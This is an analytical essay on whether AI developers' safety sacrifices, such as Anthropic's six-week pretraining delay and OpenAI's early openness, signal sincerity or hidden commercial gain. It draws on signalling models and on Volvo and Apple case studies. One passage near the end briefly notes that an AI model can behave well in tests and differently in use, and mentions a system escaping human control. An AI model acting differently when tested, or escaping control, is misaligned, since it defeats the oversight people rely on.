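# The private benefits of AI companies' safety sacrifices

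## When a costly act reveals a motive and when it does not

AI companies sometimes give up revenue, speed or control and cite safety as the reason. They have held back finished products, turned away paying customers, limited their owners' power and asked governments to regulate them. Supporters often take such sacrifices as proof that a company believes its own warnings about the technology. Sceptics reply that many of these acts also attract customers, recruits or political influence, and that some may bring in more than the company gave up. This dispute is only about motive, which does not determine whether the systems a company builds are safe.

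Most of the disputed cases come from two American developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was OpenAI's vice president of research and left in 2021 to start Anthropic, according to *Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

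A recent decision at Anthropic shows how two people can disagree about the same act. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment, roughly how well it follows people's intentions and values. He wrote that no incident had forced the decision and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym reposted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to "multiple other costly actions" in the essay, including moving researchers from building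 more capable models to safety work.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq that month, rose roughly 7% when the market opened. The delay also came after several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and the essay announcing it proposed laws that would also slow Anthropic's competitors. So a reader could conclude that Anthropic gave up part of its lead for safety, or that it reassured investors and critics by giving up six weeks.

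A private benefit is any gain to the company itself from an act done in the name of safety, and five kinds come up often. The first is customers' trust, since a bank or hospital may prefer to buy from the developer it expects to cause the least trouble. The second is recruitment, since researchers who worry about AI may choose an employer that shares the worry, sometimes for less pay. The third is a better regulatory position, which a company gains if lawmakers listen to it and write rules that match what it already does. The fourth is a brand built on caution, which sets a product apart from others that perform about as well. The fifth is harm to rivals, which a restriction can cause when it costs them more than it costs the company that asked for it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

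Amodei himself claims both the costs and the benefits. He writes that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he had defended Anthropic's record by citing a four-month hold on a model called Mythos and the company's refusal to serve firms under Chinese control. But he also writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite its safety practices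 whatever really settled the choice, and that other companies may then overrate how much those practices matter.

### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out a standard economic model of what an observer can learn from a costly act. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them but can see how much education they have. In the paper's worked example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but *y* units of it cost a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one only *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

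Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant skips education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1. A more productive one gets it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer's belief turns out to be correct. At *y\** = 1.5, a more productive applicant is left with 1.25 after the cost of education, which is more than the wage of 1, while a less productive one would be left with 0.5. At 0.8 both groups would get the education, and at 2.5 neither would.

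Education sorts applicants because it costs the two groups different amounts. Raising the bar from 1.1 to 1.9 makes education much more expensive but improves the sorting, as Spence puts it, "not one bit". If education cost both groups the same, the employer could not use it to tell them apart, however expensive it was. Spence also describes an equilibrium in which everyone pays for education and the employer learns nothing. If half the applicants are less productive, and the employer assumes that anyone below a bar of 0.4 belongs to that half, everyone clears the bar. Even the less productive applicants, who pay 0.4 to clear it, are better off with the average wage of 1.5 than with the wage of 1 they would otherwise get. Similarly, if every AI developer adopted a safety practice because abstaining would look reckless, observers would learn nothing from it about any developer's motives.

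Spence also remarks that if education were very productive relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", has the same problem. It relies on what he calls "market-like forces" to make responsible practices attractive to the rest of the industry. The better the strategy works, the more companies gain from adopting these practices, and the less adoption reveals about their motives, including Anthropic's.

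Spence's model fits AI companies badly in one respect. His applicants are numerous and rarely enter the market, so they do not build reputations for reliable signalling. AI developers are few, and the same customers, researchers and officials judge them year after year. A reputation for honesty is therefore valuable to them, and one private benefit of acting honestly now is being believed next time.

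A signaller "need not think of himself as signaling", as Spence put it; students may enrol because graduates' wages look good. Similarly, a company can recoup the cost of a safety measure even if no one there had an audience in mind. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers and warns against treating doubt about what a signal means as an accusation of bad intent. She also argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because they would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct. Workers, competitors, customers and regulators may draw quite different conclusions from the same public act.

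### Honesty without waste

A popular version of signalling theory goes further than Spence and holds that an honest signal must be wasteful. It comes from biology, where Amotz Zahavi's Handicap Principle holds that a signal such as the peacock's train is honest because it is a burden. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proved that a signal can be honest without being wasteful.

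In the simpler of their two models, the signaller's fitness is a benefit plus a trade-off function, which they expanded around the point where signals are honest. For honesty to hold, the slope there has to make the honest signal a possible best choice for the sender, and the curvature has to make any departure from it a loss. The constant term is the cost to honest signallers, and it can be positive, zero or negative without affecting honesty. If it is negative, the signal benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. They also found cost-free and beneficial honest signals in the other model, where the parts of fitness multiply. They cite observations that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the train is a handicap.

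Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) conclude in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, which discusses humans as well as animals, that the potential cost of cheating keeps a signal honest. A safety measure that benefits an AI company may therefore still be an honest signal, because it might cost a careful company almost nothing but a careless one a great deal. For example, Amodei has committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators with employee-like access, and a company with something to hide would presumably have more to lose from them. However, the evaluators' findings are evidence of how a company behaves, and only indirectly of its motives.

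Verification matters most when the audience is a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two laboratories that each have private evidence of danger and must decide whether to share it and whether to start a costly safety project. Each may suspect the other of inflating the risk, so even compelling warnings may not lead to joint action, and disclosing only the alarming parts of the evidence can destroy trust in the rest. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

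### A rule with three quantities

Let *c* be the expected cost of an act to the company, *b* its expected private benefit, and *v* the value that the people in charge place on the added safety for its own sake, all in money. A purely commercial company acts if *b* > *c*. A sincere one also counts *v*, and acts if *b* + *v* > *c*. The act is diagnostic, meaning more likely from the sincere company than from the commercial one, only when

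*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*.

Spence's result is a special case. Take the extra wage of 1 as *b*, the less able applicant's cost *y\** as *c*, and the abler applicant's saving of *y\**/2 as *v*, and the rule gives back 1 < *y\** < 2. Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how it behaves:

| Cost *c* | Private benefit *b* | Value of safety *v* | Commercial company | Sincere company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
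| 100 | 60 | 70 | declines | acts |
| 100 | 120 | 70 | acts | acts |
| 100 | 20 | 70 | declines | declines |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | declines | acts |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 70 | acts | acts |

The $10 million act separates the two companies, but the $1 billion act does not. An act is a net sacrifice if its expected cost exceeds its expected private benefit. If the expected benefit covers the cost but the company presents the act as a sacrifice, the act is a disguised investment, whatever the motive. In another case in the table, the sincere company declines an act that costs $100 million because $20 million of benefit and $70 million of concern total only $90 million. Refusing a very expensive sacrifice therefore does not prove that a company is indifferent.

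All this assumes that both companies face the same *b* and *c*. If they do not, as might happen with the embedded evaluators, each company's decision depends on its own *b* and *c*, and the same measure may leave one company better off and the other worse off.

### From the rule to probabilities

Outsiders never know the three quantities exactly, so they can only estimate the probability that a company is sincere. Suppose an act costs $100 million, a sincere company would value the safety at $70 million, and an outsider thinks *b* is equally likely to be anything from $10 million to $110 million. A commercial company acts only if *b* is above $100 million, which has a probability of 0.1. A sincere one acts if *b* is above $30 million, which has a probability of 0.8. The act is therefore 8 times as likely from a sincere company as from a commercial one, a likelihood ratio of 8. An outsider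 who began at even odds should now put the chance of sincerity at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

Now suppose most commercial companies would have acted too, raising the 0.1 to 0.7. The ratio falls to about 1.14, and the same outsider moves only from 50% to 53%. Larger private benefits would probably make the sincere company more likely to act as well, but even if it were certain to act, the figure would only reach 59%.

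Two observers can agree on every fact about a sacrifice and still disagree about whether the company is sincere, because their conclusions depend a good deal on how likely they thought sincerity was beforehand. Someone who gave it a 10% chance would go to 47% after the more revealing act and to 11% after the less revealing one.

Declining to make a sacrifice is also evidence about a company's motive. If a company with a safety motive would act with probability 0.8 and one without it with probability 0.1, not acting should lower the probability of that motive from 50% to 18%. A company's own list of its sacrifices is therefore hard to use, because it leaves out the ones the company declined to make. Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic's whole record is mixed. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act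 by pressures that are not obvious. A long list can also overstate the evidence. Ten independent acts with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 each would raise an outsider's estimate from 50% to 79%. But if the company made all ten because it discovered one thing, for example that caution sells, together they provide little more evidence than one.

Whether an act was a sacrifice depends on the benefit the company expected when it decided (ex ante), which may differ greatly from the benefit it received (ex post). An act that costs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $400 million has an expected benefit of $40 million, so a commercial company would not do it. Even if the $400 million arrives, the act was a net sacrifice at the time of the decision. If the same outlay instead had a nine-in-ten chance of bringing in $200 million, the expected benefit would be $180 million, and it would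 be a sound investment even if the company got nothing back.

The jump in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of why Anthropic delayed, because management did not know the figure when it made the decision. Nolan also reports weekend rumours, unconfirmed by the company, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and these alone could have moved the price. Amodei's stated expectations are a better guide. He describes the pull of responsible practices on recruits and rival companies as "very strong", so he almost certainly expected some private benefit. Once a company has seen restraint bring in customers, it has reason to expect the same again, so a second sacrifice of that kind reveals less about its motives than the first did.

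If a safety measure turns out to have been likely to make money, it loses most of its value as evidence of sincerity, but it does not become evidence of cynicism. People who care about safety have no reason to avoid profitable measures. If a sincere company takes every safety measure that a commercial one would, plus some others, it is at least as likely to take any given measure, so the likelihood ratio of sincere to commercial motives cannot fall below 1.

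The exception is a company that could have taken a stronger measure but chose a weaker, more profitable one. If a sincere company would probably have taken the stronger measure, the choice does count against sincerity. Mowshowitz calls the standard that Anthropic presents to the industry as a model "woefully inadequate". That is a criticism of Anthropic's safety, and it would also be a criticism of its motive only if Anthropic could realistically have done more.

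### Whose money and whose motive

A company's motive can belong to several of the people in it. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, sets out three accounts of why firms do good at apparent cost to themselves. The simplest is long-run profit. Managers who chase this year's results neglect spending on reputation and goodwill that would pay off later, and responsible conduct corrects that mistake. In this account *v* is zero, and an outsider who sees a sacrifice has added up *b* over too short a period.

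Their second account is that companies give on behalf of their stakeholders. Some customers will pay more, some employees will accept lower pay and some investors will take a lower return in exchange for conduct they approve of. They act through the company because they could not easily do the same good separately. If an engineer turns down a better-paid job to work for less at a cautious AI laboratory, the laboratory saves money on her salary, and her sacrifice for safety becomes part of its private benefit. Real concern for safety can therefore drive a company's conduct even if none of its managers share it.

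Bénabou and Tirole regard the first two accounts as compatible with maximising profit, but not the third, in which managers or directors act on their own convictions and give away money that would otherwise go to shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman objected to corporate charity on these grounds, arguing that executives should do good at their own expense. Only the third account requires the expected cost to exceed the private benefit, and Amodei's talk of forgone revenue implies this account. If he is right about that revenue, the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 will pay for part of any further sacrifice.

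## Volvo's safety branding and Apple's privacy stance

Volvo has used safety to sell cars for decades, and Apple has used privacy to sell phones for more than ten years. Both companies have made sacrifices for these values and have also profited from them. Their records are much longer than any AI company's, so they are better evidence of how such choices turn out.

### The belt Volvo shared

Volvo seems to have let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design for free. According to the popular story, Volvo invented the belt in 1959 and gave the patent away to save lives, probably giving up a fortune, but it is less clear how much the company gave up.

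Nils Bohlin had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab before Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, recruited him in 1958. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, one of Engellau's relatives had died in a road accident, partly because of the shortcomings of a two-point belt. Belts of that kind ran diagonally across the chest and fastened beside the ribs, where the buckle could injure soft organs in a crash. Bohlin ran one strap from an anchor behind the shoulder, through a loop at a low anchor beside the seat, and back across the hips to a third anchor. The wearer could put it on with one hand, and it stayed in position under load.

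Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958. The US Patent Office granted the American patent, Bohlin's *Safety belt*, on 10 July 1962, with Volvo as its owner. Its two claims cover a particular arrangement of anchors and strap, and the record lists six earlier American patents, including one from 1955 in Elizabeth Griswold's name for a combined shoulder and lap belt. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether Volvo's belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed. Volvo Cars describes the design as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation".

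Some of the work behind Volvo's belt may also have come from a public body. Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, sought a seat belt in the mid-1950s because its workers had so many road accidents. Vehicle makers told it that belts would frighten motorists, so two of its engineers developed a diagonal belt themselves. In Vattenfall's account, Volvo became interested in 1956 through a surgeon who advised the power company and knew Engellau, and the belt that Volvo made standard in 1959 drew on Vattenfall's research. *The seat belt* (Andréasson and Bäckström, 2000), a history that Vattenfall published, adds that this research included three-point designs until the company left the task to industry in 1959. Vattenfall has an interest in claiming credit, but Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* also describes a prototype that someone presented to Volvo and that Bohlin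 then perfected.

Volvo Cars writes that it "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers, and Volvo Group writes that others could use the belt "without payment or claims". The patent contains no such offer, though a patent would not normally include one. Volvo kept ownership of the patent, which gave it the option of charging later. It could have let everyone use the belt simply by publishing the design, which would also have stopped anyone else from patenting it. The often-quoted reason for the decision, that the belt was worth more as a free life-saving tool than as a source of profit, comes from a British motoring website's 2013 retrospective, so it is poor evidence of what Volvo's managers were thinking in 1959.

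### What the patent might have earned

Any estimate of the lost royalties depends on assumptions. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, puts the cost of making a belt in the mid-1950s at about $5. A 5% royalty on that cost would have been 25 cents a belt, or 50 cents for a car with two front belts.

In 1959, Volvo had little reason to expect much income from licensing its belt patent. Ronan reports that 11.2% of Ford's 1956 models were ordered with belts. If rivals had paid the royalty on the same share of the 6.1 million cars that American makers built that year, Volvo would have received about $340,000 a year. Demand grew much larger once governments began requiring belts, as Germany did for all new cars from January 1974, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article by the German patent office (DPMA). American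 patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so Volvo's ran until 1979. If rivals had paid on 50 million cars by then, Volvo would have earned $25 million, or $100 million at a dollar a belt. Even these figures may be too high, because a carmaker unwilling to pay could have challenged the patent by citing the Griswold belt, or fitted lap belts instead.

Volvo's gain is harder to estimate because its reputation for safety is older than the belt. In its 1936 sales handbook, Volvo called safety the fundamental principle of all its construction work. Volvo Cars made an operating profit of 14.3 billion Swedish kronor in 2019. If only 1% of that came from its safety reputation, the reputation was worth 143 million kronor, or about $15 million, that year. Allowing for inflation, seven or eight such years would make up for $25 million of royalties in the 1970s.

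But most of that reputation surely comes from building safe cars, and only a little from sharing one patent. Sharing it could even have weakened the brand, since a belt that only Volvo offered would have made its cars more distinctive. On the other hand, Volvo Cars says that customers at first resisted the three-point belt. A small carmaker that fits an unfamiliar safety device may make its own cars seem dangerous, a problem that goes away when every other carmaker fits one too.

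Volvo might have shared the patent even if its motives were purely commercial, because the expected royalties were small and the patent was open to challenge. Its decision to fit the belt as standard in the Nordic countries in 1959 is better evidence of a safety motive, because Volvo bore the expense and buyers had not asked for the belt. By Ronan's figures, fitting five belts in each of the 1.5 million cars Ford hoped to sell in 1956 would have cost Ford $37.5 million, and it chose to sell belts as an option instead.

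### Ford and the belief that safety did not sell

Ford's experience shaped what the car industry expected from selling safety. Its 1956 models had stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly in a crash and a mirror less likely to scatter broken glass. Seat belts and padding cost extra. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it to promote safety, which no carmaker had funded as a major selling point before.

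Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, had several reasons for it. Ford had barely restyled its cars that year, while General Motors (GM) had substantially restyled its Chevrolets, so safety gave Ford something new to advertise. McNamara also warned colleagues that the government would intervene if carmakers did not act. Yet Ronan finds much to suggest that he cared about safety for its own sake. He had long criticised the industry's emphasis on speed and horsepower, and he pushed the plan through despite opposition from older executives who thought that any mention of accidents hurt sales. A manager could have approved the campaign out of sincere concern for safety or for purely commercial reasons.

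Chevrolet pulled ahead around the end of 1955, and in late January Ford's management ordered the public relations department to play down safety. By late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned it. According to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, from the museum The Henry Ford, the campaign did not increase car sales and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell".

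Ronan disputes that conclusion. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Buyers ordered safety padding on 45% of the cars, whereas only 6% had wanted tinted glass and 25% automatic transmission in the first year those were offered. McNamara told a congressional subcommittee that Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 buckles a day from makers used to supplying about 50 a month, mainly for aircraft, and that it could not keep its dealers stocked. In a company questionnaire, 14% of buyers named safety as their most important reason for choosing a Ford.

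Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars in a bad year. If they were right, the safety advertising cost about $36 per extra car and would have been an excellent investment. But these officials were defending their own campaign, and Ronan was writing for the agency that regulates car safety. The sales figures are enough to reject the idea that safety ruined Ford's year, but they don't show how many cars Ford would have sold with ordinary advertisements.

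Ford may have had another reason to stop. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom Ronan cites, wrote that GM executives feared talk of collisions would put people off driving and pressed former colleagues at Ford to end the campaign. Ford's safety advertising had also changed what GM, its largest competitor, sold. GM had earlier decided not to offer seat belts, but by late 1955 it was offering them as an option.

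Three years later, a carmaker that accepted the industry's view of Ford would have expected little return from fitting belts as standard, though one that had studied Ford's order books might have been more hopeful. Volvo's decision is therefore somewhat better evidence of sincerity than it seems today, when the success of its safety brand is well known.

### The speed cap

By 2019 Volvo had much more reason to expect a return. That March it announced that it would limit all its new cars to 180 kilometres (112 miles) per hour. "I think we will attract more buyers than we'll lose," its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, told Rolander (2019) in *Volvo Cars to End Limitless Autobahn Thrills by Capping Speeds*. He admitted to Reuters that the cap might put off a few people in Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no speed limit, but *Volvo to limit car speeds in bid for zero deaths*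 (Frost, 2019) notes that Volvo's buyers often choose the brand for its safety.

When the cap took effect in 2020, Volvo Cars presented it as a duty it would meet "even if this means losing potential customers". This is close to a textbook disguised investment, because the company described a possible loss although its chief executive, Samuelsson, had forecast a net gain. He may well have cared about road deaths too, but the cap is weak evidence that he did.

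The cap probably cost Volvo little. IEEE Spectrum's *Volvo Sets a Top Speed for All its Cars* points out that it would mainly affect drivers who break the law or use Germany's unrestricted roads, and suggests that Volvo may have wanted to show it was serious about its goal of zero deaths. Some customers threatened to withdraw their orders, according to Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter*, and a German tuning firm set about removing the limiter. But a Volvo executive told CARmag.co.za, in *Volvo says response to 180 kmh speed limit has been mainly positive*, that most reactions were favourable, and he compared the cap to the seat belt. Volvo sold a record 705,452 cars in 2019, but this doesn't show how the cap affected sales, because it had not yet reached every new car.

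### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

Apple makes most of its money from devices and services and much less from advertising, so protecting users' data costs it less than it would cost Google or Meta. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has compared Anthropic with Apple, whose stand on privacy has drawn the same suspicion as AI companies' stands on safety.

The best-known dispute began after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered the husband's locked work iPhone, which belonged to his employer, the county. The phone imposed growing delays after wrong passcodes and might erase its data after ten. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these obstacles and let investigators enter guesses electronically. Apple had already handed over the phone's available online backups,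 but it refused to write the software. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued in an open letter that the same tool could unlock other people's phones.

Three days later the Justice Department asked the court to compel Apple to comply. The department wrote that Apple's refusal appeared to rest on "its concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy". Apple replied that nothing could be further from the truth.

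Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, which is little for a company of its size. Losing customers' trust by complying would have hurt it far more, and other governments could have demanded the same help. Apple therefore had good commercial reasons to refuse. But it also had reason to hesitate, because a Pew survey that month found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and only 38% thought it should not. In late March the FBI got into the phone with outside help and the government dropped the case, so Apple never had to decide whether to defy a final order. The Justice Department was probably right that refusing suited Apple's business, but this does not show that Cook's stated reasons were false.

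### App Tracking Transparency

Five years later, Apple made a change whose costs fell mostly on other companies. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps could once read unless the owner found the setting that blocked it. Suppose a woman saw an advertisement for shoes on Facebook and later bought them in the shop's app. Both apps could report the same code to Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta then knew the advertisement had worked and could show it to people like her.

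App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced in April 2021, works in four steps:

1. An app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites must first show a prompt from Apple.
2. The user chooses between allowing the tracking and asking the app not to track.
3. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros in place of the identifier, and Apple's rules forbid the developer to use a substitute such as a scrambled email address.
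4. Advertisers can still use a tool of Apple's that reports, after a delay, how many installations a campaign produced without identifying the people involved.

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion in sales that year, equal to about 8.5% of its 2021 revenue. Meta had an interest in portraying itself as a victim, but investors believed that something had gone badly wrong, and its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. (Weak forecasts and new competition also contributed.)

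Apple's own advertising business fared better. The rules define tracking as linking data from different companies, so Apple could keep using its own App Store data to choose advertisements there without showing the tracking prompt. From late 2021 it asked users about personalised advertisements in a separate, differently worded prompt. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2021, using data from the measurement firm Branch, that Apple's share of the iPhone app downloads that follow a click on an advertisement had risen from 17% to 58% within a year. Part of the rise may only mean that rival advertisements had become harder to measure. Apple could also gain if developers who earned less from advertising began to charge users, since it takes a commission on many in-app payments.

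Competition authorities in three countries have objected to the way Apple designed the system:

| Country | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice, because Apple's prompt did not meet French consent rules | €150 million fine, March 2025 |
| Italy | The same double request for consent, which Apple could have avoided by letting developers ask once | Fine of about €98.6 million, December 2025 |
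| Germany | Stricter rules for other companies than for Apple, and prompts that steered users towards agreeing to Apple's own use of data | Preliminary finding against Apple, February 2025; consultation on Apple's proposed changes, December 2025 |

The French authority did not object to the system's aim, but found how Apple carried it out neither necessary nor proportionate. It did not order Apple to abandon the prompt. In Germany, Apple offered to make its own prompts and those for other companies more alike.

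Apple could have given users the same protection while treating its own advertising like everyone else's. It chose a design that favoured itself, which is some evidence that privacy wasn't its only motive, even if the prompt protects people. These findings don't settle the question of motive. App Tracking Transparency also raised rivals' costs, and AI companies that ask for regulation face suspicion that they want to do the same.

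### When privacy would have cost Apple more

In China, Apple's privacy stance conflicted with a much larger business. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 required companies to keep certain data inside the country. In February 2018, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a partner company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and stored the encryption keys in China too. Chinese authorities could then seek data through their own courts instead of the American legal system. Apple said it had argued against the requirement, that it kept control of the keys, and that withdrawing iCloud would have made its customers less secure.

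Greater China brought in $44.8 billion in Apple's 2017 financial year, nearly a fifth of its revenue, and most iPhones came from Chinese factories. Apple's compliance suggests that it valued its Chinese customers' privacy, plus any benefit to its brand from protecting it, less than what it stood to lose in a confrontation. Because it stood to lose so much, its decision is weak evidence of how much it cares about privacy.

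Apple's arrangement with Google is more telling, because Apple could have changed it without leaving any market. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser, according to evidence in the US antitrust case against Google. That equalled about a sixth of Apple's operating profit. Google's main business is the kind of personalised advertising that Apple criticises, and Apple receives a share of the revenue from Safari searches. Cook has defended the choice by saying that Google's search engine is the best and that Safari limits tracking.

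Apple had a less expensive option. Gabriel Weinberg, the head of the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that he had talked with Apple about making it the default in Safari's private browsing mode, a change that would have affected only a small part of the search traffic. Apple kept Google, and one of its executives testified that he doubted DuckDuckGo's privacy claims because it relied on Microsoft for search results. The objection may have been sincere, but it also protected a very profitable contract.

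The British case was easier for Apple. In early 2025 the press reported that the UK government had secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users abroad. In February Apple stopped offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents even Apple from reading a customer's backups. It said existing users would eventually have to turn the setting off. Apple repeated that it had never built a back door into its products and never would, and it challenged the order before a tribunal. That August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users.

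Apple's withdrawal of the setting left British customers without the protection, but it allowed Apple to keep selling phones in Britain without weakening its products worldwide. A company acting only on commercial motives would probably have done the same, since a secret way into every customer's backups could have ruined Apple's reputation everywhere, while few people were likely to abandon their iPhones over an optional setting. The episode shows that Apple will resist a government, but it reveals less about Apple's motive than turning down Google's money would have.

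### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The most useful lesson from these two companies is where to look for evidence. Outsiders can learn more about the speed cap from Samuelsson's interview than from Volvo's later sales, and AI executives sometimes make forecasts like his. Apple's record also suggests comparing how a company acts when a principle hurts a competitor with how it acts when the same principle threatens its own largest contracts.

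An AI company that gives a safety technique to its rivals may also be protecting its own business, because an accident at one developer could lead to strict rules or public fear that hurt the whole industry. Volvo may have benefited in a similar way from sharing its seat belt, since belts in other makers' cars could have made its own seem less alarming.

However, safety is much harder to check in an AI model than in a car. Seat-belt buyers also needed help judging what they bought. Ronan describes how the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956 and found two-thirds inadequate, including belts that carmakers offered on new Chevrolets and Packards. But the testers could pull a strap until it broke, and the belt a customer bought would behave much like the one they had tested. Ford compared 81 cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them and found about 60% less injury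 with belts. An AI model can behave well in a test and differently in use, and its most serious failures may be too rare to appear in a sample that small. Developers also replace their models every few months. Customers therefore have to rely more on the developer's reputation, which gives the developer a stronger reason to look careful and makes it easier to look careful without being careful.

Seat belts and encrypted phones protect the people who buy them. AI customers will likewise pay for a model that does not leak their documents or delete their files. But the worst harms feared from AI, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon or a system escaping human control, would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developer. A hospital or bank has little commercial reason to pay extra to protect strangers, so a developer can expect its customers to pay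 less for preventing these harms. Spending to prevent them is therefore better evidence of a developer's motives than spending on reliability, unless recruits, investors or governments reward the company for it.

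## OpenAI's founding promises and the recruitment of researchers

OpenAI had no customers when its founders made their first sacrifices, so most of what they gained in return came from researchers. They announced the laboratory as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", and it would share any patents with the world, according to the announcement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*.

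As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shares to sell to investors or to give to staff. Publishing its research also let richer competitors copy its work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned in January 2018 that a lab too poor to compete with Google might only be helping Google "for free" by working in the open.

Neither promise cost much in 2015. OpenAI had no product to protect, its backers had announced $1 billion in funding, and the laboratories of Google and Facebook already published much of their own work. The cost rose as research came to need more computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, explaining that it had not been able to raise enough money as a non-profit. (It is now a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation.)

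It was also unclear whether openness made anyone safer. A few weeks after OpenAI's launch, a critic wrote to Elon Musk, its co-founder and main donor, that giving away AI research might increase the danger to the world. A fuller copy of the email thread at Internal Tech Emails, an online archive, suggests that the critic was Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind laboratory.

### What the founders wrote in private

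Musk forwarded the criticism to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied on 2 January 2016. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, and it also appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that the emails showed Musk accepting that OpenAI would not always share its science.

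Other emails show that the founders were thinking about recruitment from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a non-profit whose staff would still get "startup-like compensation if it works". Three days before the launch, Musk wrote of the announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his draft, he admitted that the pay was lower than others would offer, and hoped that the goal and structure would matter more to the best researchers.

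In September 2016 Musk put a rough price on OpenAI's image. Microsoft had offered $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk objected, and after Microsoft dropped the promotion, he wrote that it would be "worth way more than $50M" not to look like a marketing tool for Microsoft. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety.

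Private records like these show what people expected when they made a decision better than public announcements do, because the people an announcement is meant to attract will read it. In March 2016, for example, a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that OpenAI would always do what most benefited the world, and that this meant sharing research for now but perhaps not later. The draft did not mention recruitment, which Sutskever had given two months earlier as a reason for sharing research.

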